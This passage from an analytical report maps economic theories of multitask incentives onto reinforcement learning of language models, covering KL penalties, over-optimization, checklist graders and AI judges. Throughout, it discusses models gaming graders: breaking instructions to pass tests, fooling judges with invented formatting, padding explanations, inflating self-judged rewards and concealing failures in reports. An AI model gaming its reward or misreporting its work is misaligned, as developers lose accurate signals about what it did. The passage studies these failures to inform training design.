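| *VerIF* | Following instructions | Solving math problems | No sign of it | Little change, possibly a small spillover |

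In most of the clear cases of displacement, the unscored duty made a high score less likely, but not because tokens were short. The model was worse at math in Ukrainian, and the limit on requests ruled out extra work. These cases support the general prediction about competing duties, but they don't test the effect of a limited token budget, which is the closest parallel to a worker's limited time.

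None of these experiments varies both the agent's budget and the grader's coverage. Shen comes closest, penalizing violations and varying the share of conflicting tasks, but didn't vary the agent's token limit. For the coding agent, an experiment that varied both would train copies of one model under a tight or a generous token limit, with a grader that scores either the tests alone or the tests and the documentation. It would need several runs of each version and a comparison with random rewards. Reviewers outside the training process would judge the documentation and the honesty of the final report.

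If the duties compete for tokens, documentation should decline most when the token limit is tight and the grader scores only the tests. An equal decline under both limits would suggest another cause, such as inattention to the instructions or a change in how the agent writes. Neither grader scores the final report, so it would provide a second check. If scoring the documentation made the report worse under the tight limit but not under the generous one, the broader grader would have shifted the neglect from the documentation to the report.

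## Would weaker incentives help?

A weaker incentive protects an unscored duty if breaking that duty earns a higher score than honoring it. If both earn the same score, a weaker incentive reduces violations only by reducing all successes, including those that honor the duty. In both cases, the result depends heavily on how often the model honored the duty before training.

### What is a weak incentive in training?

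A fixed wage is the weakest incentive for a worker, because her pay doesn't depend on her score. The equivalent in training is to give every attempt the same reward. No attempt then gets an above-average reward, so the model keeps its reference policy, which is how it behaved before this reinforcement training.

Developers can also weaken the incentive without removing it.

| Change to training | Effect | Closest arrangement for a worker |
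|---|---|---|
| Fewer updates or early stopping | The reward works at full strength for a shorter time | A full bonus that ends early |
| Smaller reward weight | Slower training, unless there is another reward or a penalty to weigh it against | A lower bonus rate |
| Cap on reward | Scores above the cap earn nothing extra | A bonus with a ceiling |
| KL penalty | The model pays a charge for moving away from its reference policy | A lower bonus rate, or a fixed wage if the penalty is very large |

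Stopping training early doesn't undo neglect that has already developed, whereas ending a worker's bonus would. Lowering the reward weight does little by itself, because halving every reward halves each update and the model only takes longer to learn the same behavior. Capping the reward changes nothing for unit tests that score 0 or 1, because their reward already can't exceed 1.

The KL penalty resembles a willing worker's cost of effort because it reaches its minimum, zero, when the model behaves as it would have anyway.

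### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of response y under the reference policy and π(y) its probability after training. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved:

KL = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the model now often gives responses that used to be rare. With a reward R(y) and a penalty of strength β, training tries to maximize:

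Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

A smaller β means a stronger incentive. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution. The probabilities must add up to 1, and at the maximum every response satisfies:

R(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + μ = 0

Here μ is the same for every response. Rearranging gives:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

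Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two responses a and b, the new odds are therefore:

π(a)/π(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp([R(a) − R(b)]/β)

If a and b earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their odds stay the same. If one earns slightly more, the odds shift slightly. By contrast, the home contractor in Proposition 1 moves all his effort to the paid task even if the bonus is tiny.

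### An example with two tasks

Suppose the coding agent's reference policy passes the tests properly in 30% of attempts, passes them by breaking an instruction in 5%, and fails in 65%. On a harder task, the figures are 1%, 5% and 94%. Every pass earns 1 and every failure earns 0. The formula multiplies the share of each kind of pass by exp(1/β), then rescales all three shares so they add up to 100%.

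| Task and penalty (illustrative) | Proper pass | Pass that breaks an instruction | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, before training | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| Easier task, β = 1 | 51% | 8.5% | 41% |
| Easier task, β = 0.2 | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Easier task, β near 0 | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Harder task, before training | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Harder task, β = 1 | 2.5% | 12% | 85% |
| Harder task, β = 0.2 | 15% | 75% | 10% |
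| Harder task, β near 0 | 17% | 83% | 0% |

Whatever the value of β, one pass in seven breaks an instruction on the easier task, and five in six do on the harder task. A developer who raises β to reduce violations therefore reduces proper fixes in the same proportion. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a lower bonus can restore work on the unmeasured task, but here raising β only produces more failures.

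For a single task, this makes the best incentive all or nothing. On the easier task, the developer should train as hard as possible if a violation does less than six times as much harm as a proper fix does good, and otherwise not train at all. On the harder task, the same rule applies, but the harm must be less than one-fifth of the good.

A moderate incentive can be best when the same β applies to both tasks. If the tasks are equally common, and a proper fix counts as 1, a violation as −1 and a failure as 0, the average value of an attempt is 0.105 before training. It rises to 0.18 at the best β (about 0.57), then falls to 0.02 as β approaches 0. As β decreases, the easier task provides most of its gains early, while violations on the harder task keep increasing.

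Weaker incentives work as the 1991 model predicts when a violation earns more than a proper pass, as it did in Shen's experiments. If a proper pass on the easier task scored 0.8 and a violation scored 1, there would be 0.2 violations per proper pass at β = 1, 1.2 at β = 0.1, and 9 at β = 0.05.

Even under a strong incentive, an agent may keep performing a duty that makes success less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the earlier token-limit example, the agent documented 80% of its attempts, which lowered their pass rate from 60% to 54%. The KL formula predicts that it would document 78% of attempts as β approaches 0, because documented attempts that finish in time score as well as any others. The earlier calculation predicted almost complete neglect, but it let training change only how often the agent documented, not which documented attempts it made. A real agent's documentation rate would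 probably be between the two predictions.

### Why might training miss this optimum?

Without a penalty, training may favor the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed an idealized learner with a separate adjustable number for each outcome. The logarithm of the odds between outcomes i and j changes at the rate:

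pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. On the easier task, the rate is 0.65 × (0.30 − 0.05), or about 0.16, in favor of proper passes. On the harder task, it is 0.94 × (0.05 − 0.01), or about 0.04, in favor of violations. Strong training would therefore raise the share of passes that are proper on the easier task and lower it on the harder one. A KL penalty opposes this tendency but needs careful tuning, according to Sinha and colleagues. A language model may not follow the formula closely because its outcomes share parameters.

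As β approaches 0, the KL optimum becomes the reference policy with its failing responses removed. A language model may be unable to represent that mixture exactly, in which case *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that training will concentrate on a few responses that reliably pass. These responses could all fulfill an unscored duty or all violate it.

Changing the form of the penalty doesn't necessarily help. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that when the two policies in the KL divergence are swapped, the trained policy still puts almost all its probability on the highest-scoring strategy once that strategy's advantage is large enough relative to β.

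### When does more training start to do harm?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied training against an imperfect reward model. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure both the true score and the score used in training. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Researchers call this decline over-optimization.

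*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula that earlier work had fitted to such curves:

gain in true score = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Under this formula, the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. The formula also fitted methods that train on people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

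Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the true score at a given KL divergence, so a developer in their setup could have done about as well by stopping training early. In 2023, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues proposed a rule for stopping before the true reward starts to fall. The rule requires a limit on how far the grader's reward can differ from the true one.

Stronger incentives don't always lower true quality. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied methods that apply a grader without further training. In one, the model writes n answers and submits the highest-scoring one, so a larger n means a stronger incentive. They proved that, under their assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and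 then rise.

Whether stopping early would help depends on the starting policy. In simulations by Moya and colleagues that started with 30% of the accepted answers wrong, correctness rose and then fell, so stopping partway was best. Correctness had no turning point in the simulations that started with 10% or 50% wrong.

A developer can't find the turning point from the grader's scores, because those scores keep rising past it. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm can find it, but needs true scores for some outputs as well as the grader's scores.

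The type of error in the grader also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action. The policies were short programs, so a computer could identify exactly which facts had determined each decision. The true score, which measured how well the explanation cited those facts, started at 0.73.

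| What the grader rewarded | True score after 150 training steps |
|---|---|
| Citing exactly the right facts | 0.87, average of two runs |
| Citing the right facts, with some similar facts treated as the same | 0.84 and 0.81 in two runs |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.71 |
| Citing enough facts, with no deduction for irrelevant ones | 0.67 |

With the last grader, the model padded its explanations, citing eight facts in one of them when only three mattered. The grader's own score reached 0.94. This grader gave a worse result than the exact grader in all ten replications, and a clearly worse one in seven, but the size of the difference varied.

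Weaker training would have limited the harm from the grader that overlooked irrelevant facts, but with the grader that confused similar facts, it would mostly have reduced the improvement. The grader that checked only the decision soon gave every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The quality of the model's reasons, which this grader didn't score, stayed about the same.

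### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty can fail if the grader occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the grader's score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as they get larger, a policy can achieve any average score while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. The policy only has to produce an occasional output that the grader greatly overrates, and its true value may be no better than the reference policy's.

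Suppose a policy produces an error of 1,000 in 1% of its answers, which adds 10 to its average score. If the reference policy exceeds an error of t with probability 1/t², the KL divergence is only about 0.08. An error of 100,000 in 0.01% of answers also adds 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.001. If that probability were the light-tailed e⁻ᵗ instead, the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases. With heavy tails, Z in the KL formula is infinite at every β, so no best policy exists.

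Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found the scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would score very highly. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have added only about 0.02 to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 13.

Capping each score rules out this failure, but capping only the average doesn't, because rare extreme errors can still bring the average close to the cap with hardly any KL divergence. Even a cap on each score doesn't prevent neglect. The coding agent's unit tests already limit each attempt's score to 1, and violations still approach 83% on the harder task.

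Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, a weaker penalty can raise true value without limit. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. Suppose true value and error both follow normal distributions, with variances a and b and covariance c. If we select outputs that score above a high threshold m, their average true value is about:

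m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true value varies more than the error, which keeps this fraction positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, true value falls by a quarter of a point for each point added to the threshold. We would expect something like this if raising the score used up resources needed for an unscored duty. Light tails therefore don't guarantee that stronger training is safe. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which selecting for the score drives true value to its minimum.

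### What must the starting model already do?

A KL penalty preserves the reference policy's good and bad behaviors alike. Moya and colleagues show that it limits how far the model moves, but not the direction. If training starts from the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence can't exceed (1 − p)/β, where p is the initial pass rate. The probability of any behavior can then change by at most √(KL/2).

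This guarantee is weak unless β is very large. On the easier task with β = 1, the KL divergence can't exceed 0.65, which still allows violations to rise from 5% to 62%. With β = 100, violations couldn't exceed about 11%, but the pass rate couldn't rise by more than about six percentage points.

A weak training incentive works only if the model already honors the duty, just as a fixed wage works only if the employee is willing to work. The developer also needs to check how often the model honors it in attempts that pass, because training will reinforce those attempts. On the harder task, only 5% of all attempts break an instruction, but they make up five-sixths of the passes.

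In the experiments on unscored instructions, how much weaker incentives could help depends on what the model did before training. Llama already wrote mostly in Ukrainian, so a strong enough penalty could have preserved most of that habit, though it would probably have reduced accuracy. Shen's agent already broke its limit in about a quarter of attempts. Weaker training could at best have kept violations near that level, whereas a direct penalty reduced them. Some models never reasoned in Greek, so a developer would first have to teach them to do so.

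### Does weak training give up too much capability?

Developers use reinforcement learning to change the model, and a KL penalty limits that change. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that training can stall after a few hundred steps because the penalty comes to dominate the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo stopped using the penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards. Others kept it to make training more stable.

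Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on school math problems, with either a program that checked the answer or an AI judge that graded it. The table shows the share of new problems the models really solved.

| Training | Smaller model, program | Smaller model, AI judge | Larger model, program | Larger model, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
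| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The objection holds for the smaller model with the program, where the penalty lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. With the AI judge, the penalty preserved capability, and the larger model lost nearly all its accuracy without it. Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

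Stopping training early may also sacrifice little accuracy. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder math problems without any penalty, its accuracy fell in four of five difficulty groups between steps 250 and 1,000 and kept improving only on the easiest questions.

Gradient regularization did best in every column of the table. It discourages the model from settling where a small change in its parameters would sharply change the score, on the theory that a grader is often wrong there. The model can then move far from its reference policy. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that a grader might also be wrong where the score is flat. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, wrong answers became more common despite gradient regularization. The method also gives the model no information about duties the grader leaves out.

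Another method keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current model. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a small model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with these resets and 62% without them. But they also show that i rounds with penalty β have the same best policy as one round with penalty β/i. In the coding example, five rounds at β = 1 would be equivalent to one at β = 0.2, and violations on the harder task would reach 75% instead of 12%. Resets recover capability partly by strengthening the incentive, and each one lets the policy move further from the original model's behavior.

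A developer can use different incentives for different tasks. In the example, full training on the harder task raises proper fixes from 1% to 17% but also raises violations from 5% to 83%. The developer could leave that task out of training, losing little useful capability, and still train fully on the easier one.

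## Would a broader grader help?

A broader grader usually helps the principal overall, but it can make an agent neglect the duties it still doesn't score even more. Broad graders also tend to rely on an AI judge, and an agent can learn to get higher scores from the judge without doing better work.

### What happens when employers add measures

In the earlier two-task example, a bonus on one task achieved only a quarter of the gain possible with exact measures of both. An employer who can measure a neglected task can reward it directly instead of weakening the incentive for everything else.

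*Multitasking at work* (Bartel, 2017) reviews companies that tried this. In the 1990s, Safelite, an American windshield replacement firm, began paying its installers for each windshield. Productivity rose by over 40% in a year, but quality fell. Safelite then required installers to repair a faulty installation before they took on another job, so careless work left them less time for paid jobs.

An international law firm paid its partners only for the hours they billed to clients, so they had no reason to train junior lawyers or delegate work to them. The firm then lowered the commission on billed hours and added a bonus for other activities. Partners billed fewer hours and spent more time on those activities, and their teams' profits rose in the short term. But the firm had broadened its measures and weakened its old incentive at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

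A distributor of heating and plumbing products went much further in one of its British divisions, switching from bonuses based on each branch's profits to bonuses based on 16 equally weighted measures, including customer and employee satisfaction. Compared with a similar division that didn't switch, its sales and costs both rose, and its profits stayed about the same. Profits did rise in branches with more experienced managers, who seem to have better understood how to act on so many measures.

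This kind of confusion matters less in training, because the algorithm adjusts a model whether or not the model understands its score. Weighting all duties equally is still a problem, because they are rarely equally valuable.

### The duty that is still left out

Suppose a worker finds several tasks equally tiring, and her employer can't see how she divides her time. If an extra hour earns $10 on one task and $8 on another, she will spend no time on the second. To get some work on every task, the employer has to make an extra hour earn her the same amount on each. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called this the equal compensation principle in their 1992 textbook, *Economics, Organization and Management*.

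A fixed wage satisfies the principle because an extra hour on any task earns nothing, which is why it works for Holmström and Milgrom's home contractor. Equal bonuses on every task satisfy it too. If the employer rewards every task but one, that task gets no time, just as it would if only one other task were rewarded. When the unrewarded task is essential, rewarding three tasks out of four can be worse than rewarding none.

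The effect is more gradual if each duty has diminishing returns. In the earlier illustration of Wang and Huang's model, effort e produced quality √e, and the coding agent's effort on each of its four duties was proportional to the square of the duty's weight, which was 1 if the grader scored it and 1 − λ if not. If the grader scores k of the four duties, the share of effort that goes to each unscored duty is:

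(1 − λ)² / [k + (4 − k)(1 − λ)²]

This share falls as k rises, until the grader covers everything. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the developer adds duties to the score one at a time, adding the honest report last.

| What the grader scores (illustrative) | Effort on each scored duty | Effort on each unscored duty | Value lost | Quality of the report, as a share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 97% | 0.97% | 36% | 20% |
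| Bug fix and interface | 50% | 0.50% | 23% | 14% |
| Bug fix, interface and documentation | 33% | 0.33% | 11% | 12% |
| All four duties | 25% | None unscored | 0% | 100% |

Scoring three duties instead of one cuts the loss of value from 36% to 11%, but the quality of the report falls by just over 41%. If the developer's total value is the sum of the four duties, the broader grader is better. If total value depends on the worst-served duty, because one failure can spoil the rest, it also falls by just over 41%. Honest reporting may be such a duty, because a well-documented fix is worth much less if the developer doesn't know that half of it is missing.

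These figures assume that each new item carries as much weight as the bug fix did alone. Many checklists average their items instead. If the three scored duties share the original weight, each has an effective weight of 0.9/3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the report keeps its weight of 0.1. The report's share of effort then rises to 2%, about twice what it was when the grader scored only the bug fix, and the loss of value is 7%. Averaging helps because it weakens the incentive on each scored duty, but in training this has little effect without something like a KL penalty.

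A new item can also carry too little weight to matter, as happened with the small bonus for replying in the user's language.

### Judging the work afterwards

An employer doesn't have to list every duty in advance, because a manager can judge the finished work as a whole. At Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker, factory workers earned a piece rate, but in a typical year half of their pay came from a bonus based on management's assessment of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) uses this case to introduce a model of when such bonuses can work.

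In the model, a worker chooses an action a, which is also the probability that she makes a valuable contribution. She and the firm can both see whether she made it, but neither could prove it in court. There is also an objective measure that registers success with probability μa. The number μ averages 1 but changes from day to day, and only the worker knows it, as in Baker's 1992 model. If the worker's cost is γa² and the firm pays only on the objective measure, the best bonus is:

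β = 1/(1 + var(μ))

The bonus is therefore smaller when the measure is more distorted. A bonus for the contribution itself would avoid the distortion, but the firm could save money by denying that the worker had earned it. A firm that breaks its promise loses the worker's trust and has to rely on the objective measure from then on. The firm will pay only if the future value of that trust is greater than the bonus.

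Suppose γ = 1, the worker's alternative job pays nothing, and the firm discounts future profits at 12% per period. A subjective bonus of 1 produces a surplus of 0.25 per period. If var(μ) is 1, the objective measure alone produces 0.125. Trust is then worth the remaining 0.125 per period, or about 1.04 today, which is more than the bonus, so the firm pays it. If var(μ) is only 0.25, the objective measure alone produces 0.2. Trust is then worth about 0.42 today, which is less than the bonus, so the firm would break its promise. In this example, no smaller subjective bonus would be credible either.

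A fairly good objective measure can therefore rule out a subjective bonus that would have worked better. Baker and colleagues also find cases where a better objective measure supports the subjective bonus, because it makes the whole relationship more valuable to the firm.

This problem of trust largely disappears in training, because the algorithm applies whatever score the judge gives and the developer has no bonus to withhold. The quality of the judgment matters instead. Bartel warns that subjective evaluation takes managers a lot of time, and that employees may try to win their evaluators' favor when they should be working. An AI judge saves the managers' time, but an agent may still learn to write whatever the judge scores highly.

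### Checking duties at random

A grader may be able to check any duty, but checking every duty every time may be too expensive. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this problem to policing a road. Suppose the police can watch two of ten stretches and the fine for speeding is $100. If drivers don't know where the police are, the expected fine on each stretch is $20. A driver who gains $10 a stretch from speeding obeys the limit everywhere, and one who gains $30 speeds everywhere. If the police announce their positions, both drivers slow down on those two stretches and speed on the other eight.

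Secrecy is therefore better for drivers who are easy to deter, and an announcement is better for the rest. Lazear similarly concludes that schools should announce exactly what a test will cover to pupils who find learning hard, but that a vaguer standard works better for more able pupils.

A developer could check one of the coding agent's four duties, chosen at random for each task. The average reward would be the same as if the grader checked all four and averaged the results. Since training responds to the average, this would raise coverage to 100% with a quarter of the checks, although the reward would be noisier. The developer should check the same duty in every attempt at a given task. Otherwise, one attempt could score higher than another just because the grader checked it on an easier duty.

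As with the drivers, the expected reward has to be larger than what the agent gains by neglecting the duty. In the earlier token-limit example, writing documentation lowered the average score by 0.06, so if the grader checked documentation a quarter of the time, the bonus would have to be above 0.24. Moya and colleagues' random audits show that sampling can work well. But sampling can't help with a duty that nobody knows how to check, and it fails if the agent can tell which duty the grader is about to check.

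### Keeping the weights secret

An employer may measure everything but hide how much each measure counts. By contrast, *U.S. News* published the weights in its ranking of American law schools. Schools responded by creating jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures, and by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, ask when it would be better to keep people uncertain about the weights.

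Their model adds private information to Holmström and Milgrom's: one of two tasks is easier for the worker, and only she knows which. The principal wants a balance of both. Linear bonus rates announced in advance can't get both kinds of worker to do some of each task, even if the worker can choose from a menu of contracts. The principal can instead announce two pay rules, each favoring a different task, and choose between them at random without telling the worker which will apply.

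For example, suppose a coin toss will decide which of two tasks pays $15 a unit and which pays $5. A worker who puts four units into one task will earn either $60 or $20. If she puts two units into each, she earns $40 for certain. Both choices pay $40 on average, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to balance her effort.

Secrecy also has a cost, because the principal has to compensate the worker for any risk that remains. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open contract does better than secrecy if the worker has no private information, if she doesn't dislike risk enough, or if the principal doesn't value balance enough.

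Training does not meet the condition about risk, because the algorithm responds only to average reward. A coin toss between $15 and $5 has the same effect as a steady $10 for each task. Secret weights also don't help with a duty that has no measure. A developer who can measure both tasks can reward balance more simply by multiplying the two scores, as the standard recipe for coding agents does with its test results.

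### Checklists and rubrics for AI agents

Developers can broaden a grader by giving an AI judge a list of criteria, known as a checklist or rubric. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for software agents. At each step, the agent proposed several possible actions, and the judge scored them on four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining useful information, planning, and avoiding errors. The agent then carried out the highest-scoring action. In another version, the judge compared stretches of five or seven steps. Only finished runs that passed all the tests counted, and the model then learned by imitating 500 of them.

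Before this training, the model solved 28.0% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Training on runs selected by tests alone raised this to 36.6%, and adding the rubrics raised it to between 39.3% and 42.6%. In all four versions with rubrics, the trained agents also ran tests more often and finished in fewer steps. The workflow rubric encouraged writing new tests, but the agents were not consistently more likely to do so. In two versions, they wrote new tests slightly less often than with tests alone, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

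This is encouraging, but the gain may not have come from wider coverage. The judge could see the correct solution to each problem, so it could steer the agent toward the right part of the code. The rubrics also mainly covered how to solve the problem, not duties such as documentation or honest reporting.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a small language model from Cohere, by reinforcement learning with a checklist directly as the reward. Another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. A judge answered each question about the response, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers. Dash and colleagues tested the trained model on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required phrase.

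The model scored 73.9% before training. After 500 training steps, it scored 84.2% with a weaker judge and 85.0% with a stronger one, compared with 88.9% when a program checked the instructions exactly. In shorter runs of 200 steps, Dash and colleagues varied the checklist as well as the judge.

| Source of the checklist | IFEval score, weaker judge | IFEval score, stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B itself, before training | 75.1% | 81.0% |
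| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true list of requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklist with the true list added 3.5 points with the weaker judge and 2.6 with the stronger one. Replacing the judge with a program as well added another 1.3 and 0.6 points, bringing the result to 87.2%. In this setting, gaps and mistakes in the list did more harm than the judge's errors in applying it.

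The checklist reward didn't seem to displace other skills. Command R7B had no math problems in this training, but its score on one math test rose from 87.6% to about 90%. When Wei and colleagues rewarded models for following instructions, the models got worse at math. Math held steady even when Dash and colleagues used the program, which checked only the instructions, so the difference probably comes from something in the training other than a judge that also considers content.

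### Can the instructions themselves be the grader?

A developer could skip the checklist, give the judge the full mandate and ask whether the agent followed it. Dash and colleagues also tried this. With the weaker judge, a single verdict on the whole response did worse than the checklist, at 80.8% compared with 84.2%. With the stronger judge, the two methods did about equally well, at 85.6% for the single verdict and 85.0% for the checklist.

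The judges' error rates help explain this. When the weaker judge gave a single verdict, it approved 48% of the responses that met every requirement and 34% of those that didn't. When it judged one requirement at a time, it approved 87% of those that the response had met and 28% of those it hadn't. If these rates held for the coding agent's four duties, a complete attempt would score 0.87 on average with the checklist, and an attempt that missed one duty would score 0.73. That difference of about 0.15 is almost the same as the 0.14 from a single verdict. But a single verdict is always 0 or 1, so it would vary nearly three times as much from one judgment to the next, if the judge's errors on different items are independent. For the stronger judge, the difference would be 0.14 with the checklist and 0.26 with a single verdict, and the larger difference would partly make up for the single verdict's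 extra variation.

Some of the apparent errors were differences of opinion. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a prompt asks for two science fiction books and a closing phrase. A program would accept *1984* and *Brave New World*, but a judge might reject them as political fiction. A judge that reads the whole mandate can therefore enforce parts of it that a simple program misses, but it may also enforce standards that the mandate doesn't include.

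The checklist's partial credit creates a problem for honest reporting. Suppose the coding agent has only half fixed the bug, and a judge would approve the fix unless the agent admitted this. With an averaged checklist, the admission gains the agent one item and loses it another, so the agent gains nothing by being honest. In a later version of their method, Dash and colleagues gave full reward only to responses that satisfied the whole list and scaled down the credit for the rest. This raises the penalty for missing an item, but it would also penalize the admission more heavily if that was why the agent failed an item.

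The response shows whether each requirement in IFEval was met, but it doesn't show this for many of the duties in a coding mandate. The judge can read the instruction to leave the public interface unchanged, but it may not see the other programs that depend on that interface. A report that conceals a failure may look just like one from a job where nothing went wrong. Even with the full transcript, the judge can't tell whether a task the agent called impossible could have been done.

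Adding an instruction to the judge's prompt therefore increases coverage only if the score changes when the agent neglects the duty. If the judge sees only the agent's claim to have done the work, the new criterion gives the agent an incentive to make that claim whether or not it is true.

Giving the judge more evidence can take a lot of computing power. When Huang and colleagues' judge chose between single actions, it was given the instructions, the history and the correct solution, but not the result of each action. Providing those results would have required running several copies of the software environment at every step. Even a judge with all this evidence would apply only the written mandate. If the user never mentioned that the shop must charge each order exactly once, the judge might miss double charges, just as the agent did.

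### Is wider coverage worth a grader that is easier to fool?

Dash and colleagues also tried using the model being trained as its own judge. This removes the need for a separate judge, but the model can then raise its reward by judging more leniently as well as by writing better responses. By step 400, the model's IFEval score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself had risen. This is damage to the measurement under the earlier definitions, though it required neither file edits nor intent.

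To prevent this, Dash and colleagues trained the model on judgments with known answers and on examples from its own recent work, and penalized it for saying "yes" to parts of responses that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a modest improvement on 73.9%. The training also needed judgments with known answers, which a developer may not have for duties such as honest reporting.

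A separate judge doesn't change as the model trains, but the model can still learn to exploit its weaknesses, as happened with the AI judge in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. A model can also exploit a badly chosen criterion, such as the one that led Arunkumar and colleagues' model to pad its explanations.

The cosine formula gives a rough idea of when broader coverage is worth this risk, although a language model lacks the private cost of effort that the formula assumes. Suppose a judge responds equally to all four of the coding agent's duties, and also to flattering prose that has no value. If a unit of flattery raises the score h times as much as a unit of real work, the share of the first best that the judge can achieve is:

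4 / (4 + h²)

Unit tests that the agent can't game, but that respond only to the bug fix, achieve 25%. The judge achieves 50% when h is 2, and falls to 25% only when h is about 3.5. So a broad judge can be fairly easy to fool and still be better than a narrow test.

But with h = 2, the best incentive strength for the judge is 0.5, compared with 1 for the tests. If the developer switched from the tests to the judge and left the strength at 1, the surplus would fall from 0.5 to zero. The value of h may also rise during training as the agent finds more effective ways to impress the judge.

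A developer can limit the damage by keeping the tests alongside the judge. In Huang and colleagues' method, the judge chose between possible steps, but a run entered the training data only if it passed the tests. An agent therefore couldn't get a failed fix into the training data by persuading the judge. In reinforcement learning, a similar rule would multiply the test result, 0 or 1, by the judge's score.

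This rule works for documentation, which matters most when the fix succeeds. But an honest report matters most when the fix fails, and the rule would score every failed attempt zero, whether the agent admitted the failure or hid it. To reward honest reports of failure, the developer would have to give them some credit, but less than a working fix, and would need a way to check that they were true.

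## Would dividing the work or limiting the agent's options help?

Limiting an agent's options can prevent the kinds of gaming that the developer has foreseen. Dividing the work can protect duties that a second agent can take over, but an agent can't hand off the duty to be honest about its own work.

### Restrictions as a substitute for incentives

An employer who can't measure a task well can encourage it by paying less for the activities that compete with it, or by forbidding them. To study such bans, Holmström and Milgrom model a worker who divides her time between the employer's task and personal activities, such as phone calls. They assume that the employer can forbid an activity but can't limit how long the worker spends on it. For example, a ban on personal calls is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of the day.

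An hour on the employer's task is worth p to the employer and earns the worker a bonus of α. Spending tₖ hours on personal activity k is worth vₖ(tₖ) to her, and each extra hour is worth less than the one before. She continues until another hour of it is worth only what she would earn by working:

vₖ′(tₖ) = α

Her total hours also depend only on α. If the employer permits another activity, every hour she spends on it therefore comes out of the employer's task. The activity is worth permitting only if:

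vₖ(tₖ) > p × tₖ

A larger bonus makes her cut the least valuable minutes from the calls. By Proposition 3, the employer should therefore allow more personal activities when the bonus is larger. By Proposition 4, the best bonus falls as performance becomes harder to measure, so poor measurement leads to weaker incentives and more bans.

For example, suppose p = 1 and the calls are worth 1.5t − ½t². The worker's cost of T hours is ½(T − 4)², the same as the home contractor's.

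| Measure of the employer's task (illustrative) | Best bonus | Hours on calls, if allowed | Value of the calls | Value of the lost work | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (rσ² = 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Allow calls |
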